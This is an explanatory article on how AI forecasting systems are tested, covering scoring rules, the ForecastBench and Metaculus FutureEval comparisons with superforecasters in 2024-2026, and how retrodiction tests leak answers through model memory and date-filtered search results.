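# Synthetic worlds and live events as tests of AI forecasting and strategic judgment

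## Forecasts, scores and three sources of test questions

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a government falls this year. Meteorologists, economists, epidemiologists and intelligence analysts make such forecasts. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make them too. A test needs questions whose answers the model does not already have. Testers take them from real events that have not happened yet, from past events that the model must treat as still open, and from later events in a computer-generated world that are hidden from the model. These tests differ in cost, in how trustworthy their scores are, and in how closely they resemble real forecasting. A further question is whether a system that predicts well would also make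 good decisions.

### Questions and their resolution

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) defines a forecasting question as a request for a probabilistic prediction of a future event, such as whether a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election. Every question also needs a resolution rule, written in advance, for deciding the answer. The rule is easy to write for an election but can take a long paragraph for a war.

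Good Judgment Open's *When will the Kostyantynivka City Registry Office building* (2025) asked when Russia would control one building in a Ukrainian city. The rule for settling the question gives the street address and names a single source, the online map of the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank. The building counts as controlled if the map marks its location as an assessed Russian advance or under assessed Russian control, but not if Russia merely claims the area. Damage to the building makes no difference. Seventeen days after the question opened, its writers had to add a note that the institute's new map category for infiltration would not count.

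Looser wording leads to disputes, and a forecaster can foresee an event and still get the question wrong. In January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, argued over whether this was an invasion. Quartz reported that Polymarket said it was not, because the contract required an offensive meant to establish control over Venezuelan territory. Traders had wagered more than $10.5 million, and some accused the company of changing the bet after the fact. That June, a larger market got stuck on the word "permanent". Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the contract required a permanent end to hostilities between the US and Iran, but the two governments had announced only an interim agreement.

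Even a clear outcome rarely shows whether a single forecast was right or wrong. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, advisers and intelligence officers estimated the probability that he was inside. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, in a master class published by Edge (2015), put the range at about 35% to 95%, with a median of about 75%. Bin Laden was there, but that does not refute the 35% estimate, since events with that probability happen about a third of the time, or prove that 95% was a sound reading of the evidence. One outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Testers therefore score many forecasts and compare the average scores.

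### Scoring rules

For yes/no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the numbers, and some older tournaments report scores on that scale.

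Squaring the error gives a forecaster a reason to state its true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and states f, its expected Brier score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals q. For a forecaster whose belief is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

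*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as an example of an improper rule. With the same belief of 70%, the honest answer now has an expected penalty of 0.42 and the bluff 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. (If q is the true probability and not just a belief, the term (f − q)² is the forecast's excess score, which testers can compute only where they know q.)

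The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores, using natural logarithms, are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave the event 0% would get an infinite penalty, and their average score would stay infinite however good their other forecasts were.

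This can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared solar flare forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency and Trinity College Dublin. The Korean agency had the better mean Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, but its mean logarithmic score was infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten thought such a severe penalty unacceptable. For rare events, however, the Brier score is too lenient, because it hardly separates a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the large forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use different scores, the Brier score and the logarithmic score respectively.

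Many questions ask for a number: how many cities a state will lose, or how many people will catch a disease. Here the forecaster gives a distribution over possible values, and the standard score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the number will be x or less, y is the number that comes up, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the expression in brackets is the error on the yes/no question of whether the number will be x or less. CRPS adds up the Brier scores of all those questions. Say a forecaster thinks a state will lose either 10 or 20 cities, with equal probability. The score is 2.5 whichever happens. A flat prediction of 15 scores 5 in either case, because CRPS for a single-number forecast is the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

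### Calibration and discrimination

A mean score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about 80% of the events given a probability of 80% should happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that are in fact more likely.

Imagine ten towns in a war zone. Five lie near the front and four of them fall; five lie far behind it and one of them falls. Three forecasters have given these probabilities:

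| Forecaster | Towns near the front | Towns far behind | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| C | 90% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

A gives every town the base rate, which is how often events of that kind occur. Half the towns fall, so A is perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts are useless to anyone deciding which towns to evacuate. C distinguishes the towns that fall from those that don't as well as B does, but all of C's probabilities are too high.

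The columns follow a decomposition that Dimitriadis and colleagues use, in which the mean score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.25. C's forecasts are easier to correct than A's. Someone who noticed the pattern could read C's 90% as 80% and C's 50% as 20%, and would then have B's forecasts. Relabelling A's forecasts in this way would not help, because A did not distinguish between the towns.

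The uncertainty term also makes raw scores from different question sets hard to compare. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, far better than B, without distinguishing one event from another.

Tests of AI forecasters often use superforecasters as the human standard. The name comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how five teams answered hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. The winning team, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and named the most accurate 2% superforecasters each year. About 70% of them kept the title the following year, which luck alone would not produce.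 IARPA had picked questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, so the title is weak evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events. In an earlier tournament that Tetlock ran from 1987 to 2003, many experts did worse than chance, and simple algorithms beat all of them.

### One question in three forms

Testers can ask a model questions such as who will hold a given piece of territory on a given date. They can pose these as live questions, as retrodictions or inside a synthetic world.

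A live question concerns a real event whose outcome nobody knows when the forecast is made. Metaculus' *Will Ukraine be in control of these cities on January 1st, 2027?* lists occupied cities separately, and all of them were still open to forecasts in early December 2026. The site's forecasters have put Nova Kakhovka at 10% and Donetsk at 1%. A model can read the same news as they do, but nobody's forecasts can be scored until January.

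Retrodiction, also called backtesting or pastcasting, means forecasting an event that has already happened, using only what was known before it. The Metaculus question *Will Russia have significantly expanded its controlled territory in Ukraine* opened on November 2, 2023, and was scheduled to resolve on January 1, 2026. A tester can now ask a model to answer the question as if the date were still November 2023 and score the reply within seconds. Keeping two years of later news away from the model is difficult.

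A synthetic world is a generated scenario that a simulator runs and whose later states are hidden from the forecaster. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, make treaties and fight wars. The game's built-in AI plays all five civilizations to turn 60. The program then writes a report on the world so far, and the model under test uses it to answer questions such as whether Saka, one of the civilizations, will lose at least 5 cities by turn 90.

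The resolution rule is as detailed as the one for the registry office. Only cities that another civilization captures between turns 61 and 90 count, so cities that break away in a civil war are excluded. The program reads the answer from the saved game, so nobody needs to consult a map or hold a vote. It can also play on from turn 60 many times to estimate the true probability, in addition to producing one outcome. The same world supplies numerical questions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) pairs yes/no questions about a FreeCiv civilization, such as whether its treasury will exceed an earlier level, with questions that ask for the value, and scores the pairs with the Brier score and CRPS.

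### Four grounds of comparison

Contamination is any route by which a test's answers reach the model before or during the test, and contamination resistance is how well a test blocks those routes. Live questions are the most resistant because, as Karger and colleagues point out, training data cannot contain an answer that does not exist yet. Questions about past events are the least resistant because their answers are widely available in public records. A newly generated world has private answers, though the model may have read a lot about the game that produced it.

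Ecological validity is how well a test's tasks and conditions match those in which people will use the skill. An analyst following a real war has to find the evidence and decide which reports to believe, whereas the FreeCiv forecaster gets one accurate document about a much simpler world. Questions about real events can also be unrepresentative. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that forecasting sites favour topics that competitive forecasters enjoy, which may not be those a ministry or a company needs.

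Testing forecasts takes money, labour and time. Paleka and colleagues call live testing the gold standard and say that it can take months or years, by which time developers may have replaced the model. Human comparison groups are also expensive, and ForecastBench gives people only 200 questions per round, compared with 1,000 for models.

Gameability is how easily a developer can raise a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Proper scoring rules give only partial protection, because they reward honest forecasts on average, while a leaderboard rewards coming first. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who thinks either party is equally likely to win the next US presidential election. If the forecaster picks one winner and bases every forecast about 2025 politics on that guess, they have a 50% chance of beating every honest competitor and a 50% chance of scoring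 very badly.

### Forecasting and strategic judgment

Strategic judgment is choosing actions well when the results are uncertain and depend on what others do. In simple cases, a good forecast nearly determines the choice. If a needless evacuation is a loss of 1 and a missed attack is a loss of 4, the best policy is to evacuate whenever the probability of attack exceeds 20%. The threshold changes with the losses, and Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the Brier score amounts to the average loss over all such thresholds, equally weighted. The score therefore already measures how useful forecasts are for decisions, provided that the options are fixed, the losses are known and the decision maker follows the policy.

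People often bet badly even when they have a good forecast. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for half an hour. They told the players in bold text that the coin would land heads 60% of the time. Over 7,253 flips it landed heads 59.6% of the time, so the players had a nearly perfect forecast. Staking a constant 10% to 20% of their balance on heads would have given them about a 95% chance of reaching the maximum payout of $250. Only 21% reached it, and 28% went bust.

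Some of this was bad forecasting. Two thirds of the players bet on tails at some point, and those who did so most often were more likely to do it after a run of heads, as if that made tails more likely. But 18 players bet everything on a single flip. Someone who does this on heads may correctly believe that the chance of winning is 60%, but has still accepted a 40% chance of losing everything in a game that rewards patience. The Brier score for this player's coin-flip forecasts would be the same as for a player who made the same forecasts but bet a careful 20% of their money.

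The bets also don't affect how the coin lands. A commander who puts the chance of losing a town at 70% must still decide whether to reinforce it, and the enemy may attack somewhere else if it sees the reinforcements arrive.

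## Testing on live events, and where the results stand

The two main live comparisons between AI systems and expert human forecasters both began in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that includes Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. The forecasting site Metaculus runs FutureEval, a tournament series formerly called AI Benchmarking. Humans led both at first. During 2026 the gap in each became too small to distinguish from chance, although the tests use different questions, pool forecasts differently and rely on human forecasts of very different ages.

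### How ForecastBench works

Every night a program collects questions from nine sources. Four are sites where people already forecast or bet: Metaculus, Polymarket, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The institute calls their questions market questions. One from September 2025 asked whether US health authorities would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before the new year. The other five sources are databases, such as ACLED, which counts protests, riots and battles, and FRED, which holds US economic statistics. The program uses these to fill in templates for dataset questions, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in the 30 days before December 27, 2025 than its 30-day average over the past year.

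Karger and colleagues chose heavily traded market questions because these tend to be better written. Each dataset question has up to eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years away. A new round opens every two weeks. Developers receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which is too little time to answer them all by hand and leaves less room for gaming the test. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that a round in October 2025 had 250 questions of each type.

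That month the institute also split its rankings into two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard ranks models without search tools or extra training. The tournament leaderboard allows any method, including web searches, further training, and combining forecasts from several models. Claims about AI matching the best humans concern the tournament leaderboard.

An overall score gives equal weight to the average score on market questions and the average score on dataset questions. Far fewer market questions have resolved, so each one counts for much more. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' score was based on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset ones, so each market question counted about nine times as much as a dataset question.

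Newer and older models answer different questions, as do models and people, so the institute adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. For a market question, it measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market's forecast. Suppose the market gives one event 90% and another 30%, and both happen. The market scores 0.01 on the first event and 0.49 on the second. A model that gave them 80% and 40% scores 0.04 and 0.36. The model's raw score is much worse on the second event, but it beat the market there by 0.13. On the first event, it did worse than the market by 0.03.

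Dataset questions have no market price. For these, the institute uses a statistical model, known as a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as a sum:

score = forecaster's general accuracy + difficulty of the question + chance

If nearly everyone does badly on a question, the statistical model estimates that the question was hard. It can also compare forecasters who have never answered the same question, provided that other forecasters connect them through shared questions. Suppose AI model A trailed the superforecasters by 0.03 on shared questions in 2024, model B beat A by 0.02 in 2025, and model C beat B by 0.01 in 2026. C is then estimated to be level with the superforecasters, although they never answered the same question. An error in any of these comparisons carries through to the final estimate. On market questions, the market itself provides the link, so the comparison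 depends on markets being about as accurate in 2026 as in 2024.

The institute waits 50 days before it adds a system to the tournament leaderboard, because its analysis showed that rankings take about that long to settle. A preliminary leaderboard lists systems once at least 225 of their dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. Early leads there do not always last. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, but three of them had dropped below by mid-April.

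The human forecasts all date from the summer of 2024. The institute recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each of them 20 questions, drawn at random from a set of 200. They worked alone until about halfway through, when the organizers let them see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss every question, and answer extra ones if they wished. Each question received at least three forecasts and an average of eight. The superforecaster entry on the leaderboard uses the median forecast for each question. The institute also recruited 500 other people through Facebook and the survey site Prolific, who each answered 20 questions in a one-hour survey.

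### From a clear gap to likely parity

In that first round, the median superforecaster forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's median and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models also answered paired questions, giving the probability of every combination of two events, such as a recession together with a record high in the stock market. The human forecasters did not answer these, so Karger and colleagues multiplied the humans' separate probabilities as if the events were independent, which if anything understates human skill. With the pairs included, the superforecasters' lead over the best model grew from 0.026 to 0.054.

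By October 2025 the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd. The best model, GPT-4.5, still trailed the superforecasters, with a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101 against their 0.081. On market questions, it had mostly copied the prices in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

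Outside teams then entered their own systems. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes the two that tied for second place in early 2026, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. xAI gave a preview version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, web search and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, built a more elaborate system that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then forecast, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final number.

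Several people had already claimed, based on backtests, that AI matched the best human forecasters. In May 2026 a review from Metaculus, *AI forecasting in 2026*, judged backtest results inconclusive and called for more testing in live tournaments. Two months later the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems on the tournament leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system with a named developer had done before. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

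The institute tested whether the remaining differences could be due to chance. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All four values are above 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

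Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. A real gap will often go undetected in a small set of questions, and a value of 0.14 leaves considerably more room for a human lead than 0.41 does. The institute is right to say "likely," and it lists its own caveats. Its superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, the statistical link to them weakens with time, and rankings may change as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. On the preliminary board, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters, but that board leaves out market questions.

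The superforecasters' score also changes. It was 0.081 in October 2025 and 0.086 by March 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, though the superforecasters had made no new forecasts. More of their questions had resolved, and estimates of question difficulty change as data come in. Since March the institute has reported a Brier Index, on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The published figures are consistent with subtracting the square root of the Brier score from 1. This conversion makes scores easier to read without changing the ranking. Dominus warns against comparing index values from different dates.

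### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's winning tournament team, rejects the claim of parity. It has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses. That is a reason to check its arguments, most of which can be checked.

The main objection, made in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, is that AI systems that improve every few months are being compared with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The institute concedes this, but the direction of the error is unclear. If human experts have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI themselves, the old baseline makes AI systems look better against them than they are. Any drift in the chain of comparisons could favor either side.

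Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", whereas its own forecasters discuss questions and update their answers. This is only partly fair, since the 2024 exercise had a group stage in which people read each other's reasoning. Still, a few days of discussion are not the same as working in an established team. The company's smallest commissions involve at least 16 superforecasters per question, about twice the ForecastBench average. Critics challenge the forecast, and the forecasters can revise it. Research from Tetlock's tournament found that teams beat individuals. A 2024 baseline that used the company's full method would probably have been harder to match, though nobody has measured by how much.

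A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark gave humans an advantage by comparing one model with the median of a group of superforecasters. Such a median is usually more accurate than a typical member of the group. This advantage has since shrunk, because systems such as Cassi's are themselves groups of models.

Good Judgment argues that ministers and executives want to know about new situations with little data, while many ForecastBench questions reward looking up a long series of numbers. Even some market questions are of this kind. The institute's own examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Developers have also had two years to study the public templates and sources for dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters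 in 2024.

This criticism limits what parity means, but one part of it is now weaker. In April 2026 Good Judgment said market questions were where humans kept a commanding lead, with a Brier Index of 80.3 against 75.8 for the nearest AI system (Brier scores of roughly 0.039 and 0.059), but that lead had gone by July. The company still doubts whether the top systems forecast independently or partly repeat market prices, and Cassi does let a model revise a forecast that differs much from the market.

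Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions as evidence of human skill. The newspaper backtested an AI system from November 2024 and found that it only matched the market. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. Their Brier score on that decision was better than the market's by less than 0.01, and if the Fed had held rates, they would have received the worst possible score.

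In a survey the institute published in February 2026, before any of this happened, superforecasters' median guess was that AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, compared with 2030 for other experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes their reasons. Many thought an early AI win would prove little, and one pointed out that with new systems entering every two weeks, some system would eventually pass the baseline by luck. By August 2026, according to Dominus, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters.

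New human forecasts on current questions would settle much of the dispute. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, along with revised dataset questions and questions to be answered with a range of numbers. No results appear to have come out by early December. Good Judgment expects little from the round if the format stays the same, and would prefer an open contest in which people and AI systems keep updating their forecasts on questions chosen by real decision makers.

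### How FutureEval works

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by hiring people every season. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports 173 bots and 297 scored questions for the tournament that ran from January to April 2026. Each bot is a program that researches a question and submits a forecast without human help. Some questions were yes/no, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Others asked for a number, such as the average US gasoline price in April, or a choice among several options.

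A new question opened to the bots every two hours, day and night, and closed after an hour and a half. No human team could keep this up for months, so the format ensured that programs made the forecasts. Ten Metaculus Pros, forecasters the site picks for their track record and clear explanations, answered about a third of the questions. They had three days for each and could see one another's forecasts and talk in the comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days, so they had nearly the same news as the Pros. Metaculus kept the Pros' page private so that bots could not copy from it.

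To compare the two sides, Metaculus forms teams. It ranks the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and takes the top ten. Choosing them on the shared questions would have favoured bots that happened to be lucky there. For a yes/no question, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The teams then receive a head-to-head score based on the probabilities that they gave to what actually happened:

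head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. The score is the difference between the teams' logarithmic scores, so if the Pros gave 80% to the eventual outcome and the bots gave 60%, the bots score −28.8 on that question. Because both teams answer the same questions, the score needs no adjustment for difficulty.

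Metaculus also enters dozens of its own bots, 65 of them in the spring. They use the same short prompt with different models, so comparing them shows how much the choice of model matters.

### The Pros' lead shrinks

The bot team had lost every season, with its worst loss in the second quarter of 2025, but less than a year later the gap had nearly closed. Ben Wilson of Metaculus posted the newest figures on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026).

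| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (implied by the p-value) |

If the Pros gave the actual outcome of a yes/no question an 80% probability, a score of −20.03 would mean the bots gave it about 65%, and −1.25 would mean they gave it 79%. At −0.26, the two forecasts would differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

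Neither of the 2026 results is statistically significant. The two-sided p-value for summer was 0.935, meaning that equally skilled teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time by chance. The change from spring to summer was not significant either (p = 0.784). The summer score is closer to zero, but its p-value implies a wider confidence interval than in spring, so either side could still have a modest lead. The series has no score against the Pros for fall 2025, so it is hard to say when the bots caught up.

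Better models probably explain part of the improvement. Nearly all the leading bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey used recent versions of GPT-5. When Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning settings, each did better at the higher setting. The programs around the models have improved as well. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus bot with one prompt came second out of 96, but in spring 2026 the best such bot came 18th out of 173. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots.

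Adding bots to a team improves its score only up to a point. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, since each extra member was a weaker forecaster than the last. In summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far behind the ten best.

### Why the two tournaments can seem to disagree

By July 2026, ForecastBench had reported that AI had drawn level with superforecasters, and Good Judgment had reported that Metaculus's Pros had beaten the bots by a large margin in every season. Both statements fitted the published results, but the latest comparison with the Pros was a year old because Metaculus did not publish its spring analysis until September. The field was changing so quickly that a year-old comparison was misleading.

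In the spring results, the bot and Pro teams were nearly level, yet nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. This is partly because the Pros read each other's forecasts and comments, so each Pro's forecast already draws on the group's knowledge. Bots do not see each other's forecasts, so their knowledge is combined only when those forecasts are pooled.

Metaculus ranks competitors by total points, so the ranking also depends on how many questions each one answered. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points per question, a higher average than six of the ten Pros, but answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th. The intervals around individual averages are wide, and Metaculus considers the comparison of teams more rigorous. The gap between individual Pros and bots has also narrowed. In the summer only four Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places,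 down from nine.

ForecastBench asks only yes/no questions, and half the score comes from dataset questions, where looking up past values helps a lot. FutureEval's questions are more varied, though most resolve within a few months. In spring the bot team did better than the Pros on numerical questions (+3.47) and worse on yes/no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). The samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, but they show that a tournament's overall result can depend on how many questions of each kind the organizers include. The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the averages were close because the bots often won by larger margins.

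"AI" can also mean either standard models or purpose-built systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the July 2026 essay that prompted the institute's announcement, points out that Metaculus's chart of progress over time covers only standard models such as GPT and Claude. The chart still showed them well below the Pros in May. Purpose-built systems, which search more thoroughly and combine several models, do better, and these are the systems that have drawn level in both tournaments.

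FutureEval's comparison with humans is easier to interpret than ForecastBench's. Its human forecasters are current, work as a group, and answer the same questions as the bots within the same few days. ForecastBench has far more questions for ranking AI systems against each other and covers longer horizons, but its human comparison depends on a chain of estimates that goes back to 2024. The two tests' results now point in the same direction, which is better evidence than either result alone, at least for the kinds of questions they ask.

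### Markets and open contests

Prophet Arena, which researchers at the University of Chicago launched in 2025, takes its questions from live prediction markets and uses those markets, instead of a human panel, as the standard. Every model receives the same collection of news about an event, so differences in score reflect how well the models use information, not how well they search for it. The models give a probability for each possible outcome. The researchers compute Brier scores and what a person would have earned by betting on the forecasts at market prices. The second measure matters because a forecaster who repeats the market's probabilities can have an excellent Brier score but will find no profitable bets. In the first results, many models were well calibrated, but as an event drew near, market prices reflected new information faster than the models' forecasts did.

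People and bots compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup. On August 20, 2026, with the summer cup still running, a bot called laertes was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they could not compete with them. De Neufville works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts and came third in the spring cup. By November, Alexander (2026) had gone further, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialized systems.

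## Testing on past events, and how the answers leak

Retrodiction, which tests a forecasting program on questions that have already resolved, lets developers measure the effect of a change without waiting for events. On live questions, by the time a developer learns whether a change helped, the news, the questions and the competing programs have changed too. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, therefore does most of its development on resolved questions. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes the company's latest set, Bench to the Future 3, which has 1,907 questions. FutureSearch can run a new version of its program on the whole set within hours, for about $2,000, and compare it with the old version question by question. It can also rerun the same questions with different software, which a live tournament cannot do. In one experiment, it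 ran the same models in its own agent software and in the software their developers supply. GPT-5.5's score improved by 0.009 in its developer's software, while Claude Opus 4.8's did not change significantly at the same effort setting.

Past questions are also plentiful. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, while *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) sampled 3,000 of more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. But a model that already has access to the outcomes will look like an excellent forecaster.

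### Answers in the model's memory

A language model learns from text collected up to some date, its knowledge cutoff. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a current model asked who will win the 2022 football World Cup will name Argentina with near certainty, because its training data include the match reports. The easiest remedy would be to tell the model to ignore everything after a given date.

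*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments, telling them to use only what was known before January 1, 2023. Of these questions, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. If the instruction worked, and the two groups were equally hard, the models would do equally well on both. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Elections and wars get far more coverage than company results, so models probably remember them better.

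Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal the problem. When Li and colleagues asked models for step-by-step explanations, the models almost never mentioned later events, but knowledge of those events still improved their forecasts. Models trained for reasoning mentioned later events slightly less often than the others, yet had a larger gap, 0.097 against 0.067.

To check whether the older questions were simply easier, the researchers looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen, so difficulty can't explain the difference. DeepSeek may have recalled the outcomes or only the news that led up to them, but it had been instructed to use neither. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand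 Chronology?* (2025) tested a simpler skill, applying date limits to historical facts that a model can demonstrably recall, and also concluded that the results gave reason to doubt such instructions.

Careful testers therefore use only questions that resolved after the model's cutoff. But the cutoff dates that developers publish are approximate. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It could not name a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This suggests that its training data extended past October, though it could have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a visit that month. A model can also receive later facts after its main training, through data on users' preferences or the hidden instructions that a developer adds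 to each conversation. Anthropic's instructions for its Claude app reportedly included Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

A model's release date is a firmer limit on what it can know, if the developer changes nothing afterwards. But waiting for enough events to resolve after the release gives up much of the speed that made retrodiction attractive.

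### Search engines that return later pages

A forecaster needs the news up to the forecast date, so testers often give the model a search engine and set its date filter to exclude later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, the researchers fetched about 100 pages that Google listed as older than the question, and an AI judge checked each page for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

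One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, but its editors had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose main text contained no later information, but the list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages carried false dates. One was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by not listing an event, as when the search for a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024 found a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and included no war.

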